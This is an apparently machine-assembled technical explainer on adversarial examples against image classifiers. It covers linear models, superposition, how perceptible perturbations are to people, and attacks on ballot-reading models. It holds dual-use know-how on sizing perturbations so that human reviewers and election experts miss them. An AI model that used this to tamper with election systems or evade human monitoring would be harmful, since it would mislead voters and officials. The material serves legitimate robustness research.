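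Another of Tanay and Griffin's experiments fits their emphasis on overfitting even less well. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, the test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, but the tilting angle rose to about 86 degrees. They then tried PCA whitening, which rescales every direction in which the images vary, and the angle reached 90 degrees with a test error of 1.5%. An attack on that classifier needed a change of around 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to store in any image.

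These classifiers were regularized and did well on new images. Their boundaries tilted because rescaling magnifies the directions in which the images vary little, so the classifiers can use those directions without large weights. ℓ2 regularization corrects the tilt only when it acts on the weights of the original pixels, before rescaling.

There is little evidence that the same remedy works on deep networks. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* compares two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Raising the weight decay (ℓ2 regularization) from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2% and made the changes needed to fool the network larger and more visually meaningful. According to the article, however, weight decay seems to help less as models become more nonlinear.

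### A linear classifier on ImageNet

Karpathy's experiments in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* examined the question using photographs instead of digits. He shrank 1.2 million photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a softmax classifier to sort them into 1,000 classes directly from the 12,288 colour values in each. The best version named the right class 3.0% of the time, which is poor but thirty times better than guessing.

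| Regularization | Accuracy | Change needed to fool the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.6% | Noticeable |
| Very weak | 2.8% | Almost invisible |

With very weak regularization, the fooled classifier was also about 100% confident in the wrong class. Karpathy agreed with the linearity account and argued that deep networks have the same weakness because they consist largely of linear operations. The experiment supports part of that account by showing that a linear model of photographs can fail under changes nearly as faint as those that fool deep networks. Fooling a linear model therefore doesn't always require changes as coarse as those on MNIST.

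But both versions were equally linear and had the same number of features, so their difference in fragility favours boundary tilting, in which regularization controls how close the boundary lies to the images. However, the fragile version was also much more accurate than the smooth one, as we would expect if its noisy-looking weights were picking up weak but real features. Overfitting can account for the small drop from 3.0% to 2.8%, but not for the gap between 2.8% and 1.6%.

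Karpathy argued that stronger regularization makes the weights smaller, so the image has to change more to move the score. This can explain the drop in confidence, but not why flipping the label takes a larger change, because the size of that change doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights and biases. Regularization must also have changed the direction of the weights, and the smoother patterns in the strongly regularized version suggest that it did. The evidence is informal because Karpathy judged the changes to the images by eye and didn't report their sizes.

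### More concepts than dimensions

A newer explanation looks at how networks store what they have learned. Many researchers think that a network represents a concept, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more concepts than that if their directions overlap, which works tolerably well as long as few concepts are active at a time. This is called superposition. (Its literature calls the concepts "features", but they are patterns inside the network, not entries of the input.)

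Overlap causes interference. If vⱼ is the direction of concept j and aⱼ its strength, then reading off concept j gives

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other concepts i.

An attacker can make this sum large by nudging many other concepts slightly, each in the direction that helps. When 100 concepts share 20 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.2. Suppose one concept overlaps by 0.2, positively or negatively, with each of the other 99. Changing each of those by 0.05 shifts the reading by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99, although each contributes only 0.01. The arithmetic is the same as for the sign perturbation, with the overlaps in place of the weights. Superposition also gives a reason for the harmful weights to exist, which is that the network has fewer dimensions than concepts.

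Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more of the inputs when they are sparser, meaning that fewer are active at once. The researchers trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity. Vulnerability, measured as the reconstruction error an attack could cause, rose with the amount of superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, and an ordinary network had about twice as much interference as a robust one.

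Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, a standard image network, is indirect. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a network's activity as a short list of active concepts. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 concepts on average. A many-step attack raised this to 351, as one would expect if attacks exploit interference, but the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. If the count is a fair measure of interference, then single-step attacks, which the linearity account was built on, exploit little of it in that stage. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot tell how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

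Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification instead of reconstruction. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct class was the one with the most evidence in total. The network had two linear layers, which together make a linear classifier, and its hidden layer was a bottleneck with fewer units than classes.

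The best attack under a Euclidean limit is therefore the familiar one, proportional to the difference between two classes' weights. Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attacker could change the network's answer only by changing which class really had the most evidence. A linear model can thus be free of adversarial examples when it has enough hidden units and the true rule is linear.

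The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Goodfellow and colleagues had also attributed transfer to similar weights, but here the researchers could vary the similarity and see transfer change with it.

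Results on photographs are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final classification. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted such side effects. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of two units but only 0.16 with ten units, although attacks on the ten-unit network still succeeded. The two-unit network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit network. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it, and they call their account a refinement of the linearity hypothesis.

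They warn that regularization may create vulnerability, whereas in the boundary tilting account regularization removes it. In transformers without a narrow layer, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Both results can be right, because the correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks, while the LeNet comparison measured how large a change they need.

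Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition to weak features. In a variant of Gorton and Lewis's small network, 30 of the 100 inputs were strong (values up to 6) and 70 were weak (values up to 0.2). Training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels. The attack's allowed Euclidean length was roughly 1, several times the largest value a weak input could take, so keeping those inputs was bound to hurt performance under attack. A linear classifier under attack likewise does better to ignore a feature whose mean is below ε. However, the experiment's design created the gap between strong and weak inputs, and real data may not divide so cleanly.

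Salvatore and colleagues reject the older explanations and attribute adversarial examples to the volume of the region that a network assigns to each class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they sampled images that the network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A region that large passes close to almost every image, so a small change can move an image into it. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250 dimensions.

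This can't be the whole explanation for linear classifiers. A linear classifier confidently puts every input beyond some flat surface in one class, and that region has as many dimensions as the input space whether the classifier is fragile or robust.

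## Attack size and what people can see

As an attacker increases ε, the classifier may mislabel the image, people may notice that it has changed, and they may see a different digit or animal in it. An adversarial attack succeeds only if the classifier fails at an ε too small to make people misread the image. Whether the change must also go unnoticed depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone tampering with ballots has to hide the change, while a spammer can still use a message that looks odd.

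A linear classifier fails at the smallest flipping ε, which we can calculate from its weights. No formula gives the other two points exactly, so researchers have to test people or use models of human vision. The smallest flipping ε varies from image to image, which is why accuracy fell gradually in the problem with Gaussian classes. The other two points vary from person to person, so we can define the noticing threshold as the ε at which half of viewers notice the change, and the misreading threshold as the ε at which half misread the image.

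### Where the usual values of ε come from

The value 1/255 comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that a sensible classifier should ignore changes too small for an eight-bit image to record. If the original pixels are whole grey levels, saving the image in eight bits removes any change of less than half a level. Some changes made under a much larger limit also disappear. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) saved 120,000 attacked images in eight bits, with each change limited to eight grey levels. In 7,042 of them, rounding restored the original image.

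The argument from precision is weaker when a classifier can combine many pixels. Rounding to whole grey levels gives each pixel an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 levels. If these errors are independent, their average over 784 pixels has a standard deviation of only about 0.01 levels, so an image's overall brightness can reveal differences much smaller than one level. In the line images of Fawzi and colleagues, a linear classifier could identify the class only from a shift of half a level per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues restricted their claim to problems with well-separated classes, where a classifier has better evidence.

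Their ε of 0.25 on MNIST has a different justification. It is about 64 grey levels, too large a change for the file's precision to hide. In a footnote, they explained that MNIST images are essentially binary, with each pixel recording either ink or no ink. At ε = 0.25, a background pixel rises from 0 to at most 0.25 and an ink pixel falls from 1 to at least 0.75, so the two stay at least 0.5 apart. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that people read such images without difficulty, but gave no measurements. The attack that made a logistic regression confuse 3s and 7s was therefore easily large enough for people to notice, but apparently too small to make them misread the digits.

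For CIFAR-10, the usual attack size is 8/255. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a well-established standard for changes that people can't perceive. But tests with larger photographs than CIFAR-10's, which are only 32 pixels a side, suggest that many people can see a change of this size.

### How often people notice

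Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each one 50 pictures of birds, 224 by 224 pixels in size. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and attacked with ε of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Each participant saw attacks on one of two deep networks and had to decide whether each picture had been altered. Before starting, participants saw an original next to a copy attacked at 8/255, and then a second original with a copy attacked at 1/255 to warn them that the change could be hard to see.

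The participants almost always missed the change at 1/255 and still did poorly at 2/255. At 4/255 they recognised most of the attacked pictures, and at 8/255 they recognised more than 80%.

To interpret these rates, we also need the false-alarm rate, the share of untouched pictures that people call altered. Someone who called every picture altered would have a perfect detection rate at every ε and would label 80% of all the pictures correctly, because that is the share that were altered. The participants can't have done this, or they would have caught the changes at 1/255. Those pictures look almost the same as the originals, so people probably called few of the originals altered.

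Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice for a truly successful attack. They consider small attacks more dangerous when a human operator is monitoring the model. But their participants were looking for alterations, had seen an example, and saw each bird five times. An operator with no reason to suspect an attack would probably notice less.

*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on portraits meant to stop image generators from learning to imitate a person's face. At each of three attack sizes, 26 volunteers compared 30 photographs side by side with their attacked copies. They could answer that the first image was altered, that the second was, or that both were the same. They gave the right answer 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

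Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance performance, because there were three possible answers. That is correct if people who saw no difference picked an answer at random. But the two images in a pair always differed, so "both the same" was always wrong. Volunteers who gave that answer whenever they saw no difference would score 0% on invisible changes, not 33%. Estimating the share of volunteers who saw the change therefore requires knowing how the others answered.

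| ε | Right answers | Saw the change, if the others guessed at random | Saw the change, if the others answered "the same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% | 3% | 35% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 41% | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% | 82% | 88.3% |

At 4/255, most people noticed the changes to birds, but no more than about a third noticed the changes to faces. The volunteers compared faces side by side, which should be easier than judging one image alone, so the presentation doesn't explain the gap. The scoring may explain some of it. Participants in the bird survey who were unsure and answered "altered" were right about every attacked picture, whereas volunteers who were unsure about the faces and answered "the same" were always wrong. The bird survey also began by showing participants what to look for.

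The attacks may have changed the images by different amounts, even though they had the same ε. If an attack changes every pixel by four grey levels, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of the average squared change, is 36 decibels. Xu and colleagues report almost 60 decibels for their protected images, which corresponds to a typical change of about a quarter of a grey level. If that figure is right, their attack used only a small part of the change that ε allowed.

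The results for faces at one attack size are close to those for birds at half that size. About 61% of answers were right for faces at 8/255, and most attacked birds stood out at 4/255. For faces at 16/255 the figure was 88%, and for birds at 8/255 it was over 80%. But the two studies used different pictures, attacks, questions and participants, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

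### Small biases in what people see

An attack can influence people's choices even when they don't misread the image. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two attacked copies of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both copies stayed on the screen until the participant chose one. The researchers ran three versions of this experiment, with nearly 400 people in each.

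In one version, the photograph showed a cat. The researchers altered one copy to make neural networks more confident that it showed a cat, and the other to make them less confident. In another version, the photograph showed something else. The researchers altered one copy to make the networks more confident that it showed a cat, then flipped the same change left to right and added it to the other copy. The flipped change has the same size and general look but no longer lines up with the picture.

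People might still have preferred the copy that looked more distorted. The remaining version guards against this by pushing the two copies towards two different wrong classes, such as sheep and chair, and asking about both classes. People's choices depended on which class they were asked about, which wouldn't happen if they simply chose the more distorted copy.

With ε at 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, people chose the copy that the attack favoured more often than chance. The excess averaged about 4 percentage points in the cat version and about 6 in each of the others, and it grew with ε. In the sheep-and-chair version at two levels, people chose that copy 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A neural network that wasn't used to create the attack made the matching choice 85.3% of the time.

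A change of two levels biased people's choices, although most people in the bird survey couldn't tell that a picture had changed by that amount. So a change can affect people's choices even when they can't reliably detect it. This doesn't mean that they mistook one object for another. Someone who must choose which of two omelettes looks more like a cat has almost nothing else to go on, so even a very weak influence can change the choice. When participants classified single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

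Larger changes caused some misreadings. Veerabadran and colleagues briefly showed 38 people images attacked with ε = 32/255, each followed by a distracting pattern. Participants' error rates were about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than on control images, which had the same changes added upside down. In a variant with unlimited time, people confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of controls. The researchers acknowledge that the attack may cause part of this difference by hiding important details. The 13.5% error rate is still far below 50%, so the misreading threshold for these cats and dogs must be well above 32/255.

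### Why the same ε can look different

Noise is much easier to see against a plain background than a textured one, as *Learning to Observe* (2019) points out. A clear sky may look grainy after an attack, while the same change disappears in grass or feathers. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer reliably notices, and a just-noticeable-difference map estimates it for every pixel of an image.

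*GreedyFool* (2020) gives a simple formula based on brightness. If L is the brightness of the brightest pixel in a block of three by three, on the scale from 0 to 255, the threshold in grey levels is

17(1 − √(L/127)) + 3 when L is at most 127, and 3(L − 127)/128 + 3 when L is higher.

The threshold is 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. By this formula, a change of 8 levels (8/255) should be invisible on a black background but visible on a smooth grey one. A change of 64 levels to a black MNIST background is more than three times the threshold.

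Other maps also take texture into account. *Active Image Indexing* (2022) combines a threshold A for brightness with a threshold M for contrast, which is higher where the image has strong edges. The combined threshold is

A + M − C·min(A, M),

where the constant C avoids counting the overlap between the two effects twice. If A is 4 levels, M is 10 and C is 0.3, the pixel can change by 12.8 levels before people should notice.

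Colour matters too, because people are less sensitive to changes in blue. *Active Image Indexing* allows about five times as much change in blue as in green, while *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) allows twice as much. This large difference shows that these maps are rough models of vision. They also limit each pixel separately, but a person may notice a faint pattern across many pixels even when no single pixel stands out.

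An attacker can easily use such a map against a linear classifier. If pixel i may change by at most εᵢ, the most damaging change is −εᵢ y sign(wᵢ), by the same argument as for a single ε, and the margin falls by

ε₁|w₁| + ε₂|w₂| + … + εₙ|wₙ|.

The attacker can then make large changes where people are unlikely to see them and small ones elsewhere. A single ε for the whole image has to be low enough to hide the changes in its smoothest grey areas, which makes the changes in the rest of the image much smaller than they could be.

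### Measuring the distance between images

Researchers often estimate how visible a change to an image is by computing a score instead of surveying people. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of two images, and equals 1 if the images are identical. LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, compares the activations that the two images produce in a neural network, and equals 0 if the images are identical.

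Attacks with the same ε can differ greatly in LPIPS. *VeilLens* (2026) compared two attacks on street photographs at ε = 8/255 and found that one had 7.7 times the LPIPS of the other. The attack with the higher LPIPS changed 99.3% of pixels, and the other changed 61.3%. A sign perturbation is at the conspicuous end of this range because it moves every pixel with a nonzero weight by the full ε, unless the pixel reaches black or white first.

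How visible a change is depends on its pattern as well as the number of pixels. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) measured several methods for protecting portraits at 8/255. A method that adds fine grain had an LPIPS perceptual distance of 0.104, while one that adds a more structured pattern had 0.240.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared their attack with two everyday image operations. One was saving the image as a JPEG at quality 95, which loses very little detail. The other was cropping two pixels and resizing the result. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured attacks of three sizes on detectors of AI-generated images. The table gives the averages from both papers.

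| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attack, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues' attack, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues' attack, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues' attack, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

According to LPIPS, an attack at 8/255 changes an image about as much as the crop does, and roughly ten times as much as the JPEG compression. According to SSIM, the crop is much worse than the attack, probably because cropping and resizing moves edges slightly. That lowers a score based on comparing matching windows, but a person hardly notices it. Neither measure distinguishes a slight shift of the whole picture from grain on top of it, though the two look quite different.

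Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe their change as small but "not strictly imperceptible", and visible on close inspection in a minority of images. This may be too optimistic for people who are looking for changes, who noticed over 80% of attacks at the same ε in the bird survey. Eddoubi and colleagues point out that a low LPIPS supports a claim of low measured distortion, but not a claim that people can't see the change.

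*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports low LPIPS values even for JPEG images with significant artifacts. The paper also tested two variants of an attack at the same ε. Their LPIPS values were about 0.24 and 0.38, but both had an SSIM of around 0.96, so using SSIM alone would have hidden the difference.

LPIPS may overstate the visibility of an attack designed to disturb neural networks, because it relies on such a network to compare images. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 against treating distance in a network's internal activity as a measure of perceptual distance. Adversarial examples show that two images can look the same to a person and still produce very different activity in a network.

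### Attack success and detection side by side

Redgrave and Czajka also measured how accurately ordinary networks classified the same set of bird images under a combination of four strong attacks. The table compares a ResNet50, a standard image network, with the people in the two detection studies.

| ε | ResNet50 accuracy on birds | People noticing changes to birds | Right answers about faces |
|---|---|---|---|
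| 0 | 73.7% | | |
| 1/255 | 0.15% | Almost none | |
| 2/255 | 0% | Few | |
| 4/255 | 0% | Most | 35% |
| 8/255 | 0% | Over 80% | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | | | 88.3% |

The network fails almost completely when pixels change by one grey level (ε = 1/255), well before most people notice anything. Increasing ε to 8/255 gains the attacker almost nothing against this network and makes the change much easier to see. An attacker would need the larger sizes only against a more robust model. Another ResNet50, trained on attacked images, correctly classified 27.8% of birds at 1/255, 13.4% at 4/255 and 4.6% at 8/255, but only 34.6% of unattacked birds.

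Visible distortion alone doesn't explain why models fail. Eddoubi and colleagues compared their attack with random noise under the same max-norm limit, at sizes from 8/255 to 32/255. They measured how well detectors' rankings separated AI-generated images from real ones, and tested each detector on attacks made without access to it. The attack reduced this measure by 64.8% to 86.8%, while the noise reduced it by 9.8% to 15.9%.

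### Changes made against a linear classifier

The bird, face and bias studies all used changes made against deep networks. Their results may not carry over to linear classifiers, whose sign perturbation is a fixed pattern for each class. The look of that pattern depends on training. In Karpathy's experiment, weak regularization made the necessary change almost invisible. Even among deep networks, the type of model affects what people see. In another experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, people were asked which image looked more like the target class, and they reliably chose attacks made with self-attention networks over those made with convolutional networks. The self-attention attacks contained more visible edges.

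Kamal and colleagues included a linear model, a support vector machine trained to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot from grey images of 40 by 50 pixels. With 2,000 weights and one bias, it is far simpler than the three deep networks in the same study. They used a many-step attack under a max-norm limit. Against a two-class linear classifier, such an attack should end at the sign perturbation, apart from the effects of clipping.

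Six US election security experts then examined attacked bubbles that the researchers had printed and scanned. For each model, the experts chose the attack size they considered undetectable. The options were 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 255 grey levels.

| Model | Experts' choices, in grey levels |
|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 8 (two experts), 16 (four) |
| CaiT, a transformer | 4 (three), 8 (three) |
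| ResNet-20 | 16 (four), 32 (two) |
| VGG-16 | 8 (one), 16 (two), 32 (three) |

The same experts looked at the same kind of bubbles, but one accepted eight times as much change from VGG-16 as from CaiT. This is direct evidence that ε is a poor measure of visibility, even when the images are nearly identical. The linear model's pattern was neither the easiest nor the hardest to see.

An attack size of 16/255 was the most common choice overall, and four of the six experts considered it undetectable. At this size, the attack reduced the linear model's accuracy from 99.9% to 50% on digital images of blank and filled bubbles. Kamal and colleagues observed that models commonly misread every blank bubble as filled while still recognising every filled one, which gives 50% on a balanced test. The attack still worked after printing and scanning, with the linear model's accuracy at 58.3%, compared with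 97.7% for unattacked bubbles.

A second linear model completely withstood the digital attack at the same size. It was trained only on blank and filled bubbles, which are very different from each other. The vulnerable model was also trained on check marks, crosses and scribbles. Learning to recognise these fainter marks probably moved the vulnerable model's decision boundary closer to the blank bubbles. The more robust model was less useful in an election, because it classified only 90% of images correctly when they included these other marks.

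The experts' choices are weaker evidence than a blind test that mixes attacked and untouched bubbles. Printing and scanning also add noise, which may hide a change that would be obvious on a screen.

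## Whether the changed input still belongs to its original class

Robust accuracy is a fair measure only if the attack doesn't change the input's correct class, and a small ε doesn't guarantee this. The sign perturbation reduces the margin of even a classifier with perfect weights, because moving every feature against the true class is also how an input becomes a member of the other class.

### Attacks that leave the true score alone

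We need a true rule to tell whether an attack has fooled the classifier or changed the input's true class. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, assume that the label depends on a true score w⋆·x, and that the classifier's weights w only approximate w⋆. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true score unchanged, and inconsistent if the true score changes. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, had already restricted attacks on linear models to those that leave the true score unchanged, and they credit this restriction to earlier work.

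A consistent change δ has w⋆·δ = 0. We can therefore subtract any multiple of w⋆ from the classifier's weights without altering the effect of the change, so w·δ = (w − νw⋆)·δ for every number ν. By Hölder's inequality, this is at most ε||w − νw⋆||₁. The tightest limit comes from the ν that makes this norm smallest, and the attacker can reach it. With no bias, a consistent attack exists if and only if

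ε · (the minimum over ν of ||w − νw⋆||₁) ≥ |w·x|.

The unrestricted attack needs only ε||w||₁ ≥ |w·x|, which is the same condition with ν fixed at zero. A consistent attack therefore never succeeds at a smaller ε than the unrestricted attack. If w is a multiple of w⋆, the minimum is zero and no consistent attack exists at any ε, although the sign perturbation still works.

### Four features worked through

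Let the true weights be w⋆ = (1, 1, 1, 1), the classifier's weights be w = (2, 0, 1, 1), and the input be x = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which belongs to class +1. The classifier gives the first feature twice its true weight and ignores the second, but both sets of weights give this input a score of 0.4.

The ℓ1 norm of w is 4, so the smallest flipping ε is 0.4/4 = 0.1. For the consistent attack, the norm to minimize is

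|2 − ν| + |ν| + 2|1 − ν|,

which is lowest at ν = 1, where it equals 2. The consistent attack needs an ε of 0.4/2 = 0.2.

| Attack | Change | Changed input | Classifier's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sign perturbation, ε = 0.1 | (−0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.1) | (0, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Consistent attack, ε = 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) | (−0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.4 |

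The consistent attacker exploits only the classifier's two wrong weights. Lowering the first feature and raising the second by the same amount leaves the true score unchanged but changes the classifier's score. The third and fourth features have the right weights, so changing them doesn't help the attacker.

The sign perturbation removes three quarters of the true score, but that doesn't necessarily change the true label. If the label is the sign of the true score, the input still belongs to class +1, and the classifier is wrong at an ε slightly above 0.1. If the label is random and the logistic function of the true score gives the probability of class +1, that probability has dropped from 60% to 52%. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes visible attacks on images that similarly reduce the real class information while preserving the class.

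At ε = 0.15, the sign perturbation lowers the true score to −0.05 and the classifier's score to −0.2, so both rules now put the input in class −1. The classifier is right about the changed input, but anyone who kept the original label would record an error.

Keeping the true score fixed is therefore a stricter condition than keeping the label. In this example, an attacker who only has to preserve the sign of the true score succeeds just above ε = 0.1 instead of at 0.2. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their consistent error as a lower bound on the error that label-preserving attacks can cause, and the ordinary robust error as an upper bound.

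### Dimension, alignment and extra features

The ratio of the two norms, here 2/4, measures how much the restriction weakens the attacker. A consistent attacker with a limit of ε causes as many errors as an unrestricted one with a limit of ε/2. The ratio shrinks as the classifier's weights align more closely with the true weights.

Vilucchio and colleagues find that, for a fixed ε and a fixed, imperfect alignment, the probability of a consistent attack approaches one as the number of features grows. This is partly because each feature in their set-up shrinks as features are added, while ε stays the same. But under a max-norm limit the effect remains even if the features don't shrink, because small errors in many weights add up just as the weights themselves do. Suppose the features are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the weights have a cosine similarity of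 0.95 with the true weights, with the error in a random direction. By their formula, a consistent attack with ε = 0.1 then exists for about half of all inputs with 784 features, and for practically all inputs with 150,528.

More training data improves the alignment. In their calculations, the consistent error falls faster than the ordinary robust error as the training set grows. The consistent error doesn't reach zero, because even the best possible learner stays somewhat misaligned when the number of examples per feature is limited. They therefore call consistent attacks irreducible under their assumptions. The exceptions they mention are true weights that are sparse or take only certain fixed values, which a learner can sometimes recover exactly.

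When the data vary much more in some directions than in others, a classifier whose misaligned weight lies in the low-variance directions is more vulnerable than an equally well-aligned classifier whose misaligned weight lies elsewhere. This agrees with the boundary tilting account.

Overparameterization means giving a model more weights than it needs. To study it, Vilucchio and colleagues had the true rule set labels from hidden variables, while the classifier received noisy features computed from those variables, so the team could add features without changing the rule. They trained on attacked inputs and measured two errors. The consistent robust error counts every input that is misclassified after a consistent attack, including those misclassified before it. The consistent boundary error counts only the inputs that were classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it.

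Over the plotted range, adding features lowered the consistent robust error but slightly raised the boundary error. The larger models made fewer mistakes before the attack, but the attack turned slightly more of their correct answers into wrong ones. With extremely many features, both trends reverse. The fall in boundary error is then not an improvement, because the classifier's alignment with the true rule shrinks towards zero and its accuracy falls towards 50%, leaving fewer correct answers for the attack to change.

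A small neural network showed the same trends as those in the plotted range. Tests on pictures of handwritten 0s and 1s, and of sandals and ankle boots, partly agreed. The boundary error rose with the number of features, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data. The "true" labels in these picture tests came from a linear classifier that the researchers trained, so the tests didn't measure whether a person would still see a sandal in the changed picture.

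The definition also has limited uses because it requires knowing the true rule. Donhauser and colleagues point out that training a linear regression against consistent attacks amounts to already knowing the direction of w⋆, which the training is supposed to find.

### A separate limit along the signal

Shi and Ding had drawn a similar distinction in 2019 for two Gaussian classes with the same spread. They call the line that joins the two class averages the signal direction. If each average lies at a distance ||μ||₂ from the midpoint, moving every input of one class by 2||μ||₂ along this line, toward the other average, gives both classes the same distribution. No classifier can be robust to this shift, and Shi and Ding saw no reason to require it.

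One proposal limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε and its movement along the signal to a smaller value, here called c. A change that stays within both limits and still flips the label is a "strong-adversarial" example. If the true weights point along the signal, setting c to zero gives the consistent attack under a Euclidean limit.

The best attack uses up its allowance c along the signal and spends the rest at right angles to it, in the direction towards which the classifier's weights lean. For weights of length 1, the margin falls by

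c cos θ + √(ε² − c²) sin θ,

where θ is the tilting angle between the weights and the signal. (If ε cos θ is below c, the signal limit has no effect.) A classifier with θ = 0 loses only c.

In one of their settings, the inputs have 361 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and each class average is 4 from the midpoint. The total limit is ε = 5.7, or 30% of the typical length of the noise, and the signal limit is c = 1.2, or 30% of the distance to the midpoint. The formulas give these accuracies for unbiased classifiers, all of which are more than 99.9% accurate without an attack.

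| Tilting angle | Accuracy with only the total limit | Accuracy with the signal limit as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.5% | 99.7% |
| 10° | 3.9% | 96% |
| 20° | 2.6% | 77% |
| 30° | 1.3% | 36% |

With only the total limit, all four classifiers look equally bad, even the one with perfect weights. The signal limit reveals a large difference between them that ordinary accuracy doesn't show either.

Shi and Ding tested their formulas on linear support vector machines, each trained on 4,000 points and tested on 1,000. Over 1,000 repetitions of each setting, the measured error rates agreed closely with the formulas. With the directions they learned, the machines did nearly as well as the ideal classifier without an attack and under the total limit alone, but much worse than the ideal once the signal limit applied.

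In these tests, a single feature carried the whole signal. Keeping each machine's ten largest weights and setting the other 351 to zero brought it very close to the ideal. The same method failed when the researchers spread the signal evenly over all the features, although spreading it this way only rotates the coordinates. The method had worked earlier because they knew in advance that the signal was concentrated, and they conclude that this sort of robustness requires human knowledge of the problem.

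### Was the model fooled, or did the evidence change?

In the weak-feature problem of Tsipras and colleagues, an attack with ε = 2η gives every weak feature the distribution it has in the other class. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the weak features of a typical input add 18 to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the true class, and the strong feature x₁ adds about 3 when it is right. After the attack, the weak features subtract 18 instead, so even when x₁ is right the total is about −15, which means odds of more than three million to one against the true class.

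There is a good case that the model was fooled. In this problem, the label is drawn at random first, and the features depend on it. Editing the features afterwards doesn't change the label, just as adding harmless words to a spam message doesn't stop it from being spam. And a classifier that used only x₁ would have been right 95% of the time.

The attack does change the evidence about the input's class. Someone who saw only the altered numbers, and had no reason to suspect tampering, should choose the other class, as the most accurate classifier does. If we take that classifier's weights as the true ones, the attack is inconsistent, and the classifier has no consistent adversarial examples.

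The choice between these descriptions depends on what makes a label correct. If the label is a fact about the world, such as who sent a message or how someone voted, the classifier's answer is wrong and the harm is real, however reasonable the inference was. Shi and Ding go too far when they write that ordinary adversarial examples "should not be of concern in practice", because a spammer can change the genuine evidence. The classifier still learned the best rule for a world without an attacker, so its failure doesn't mean that it learned the wrong thing from its data. Someone who expects an attacker needs a different rule.

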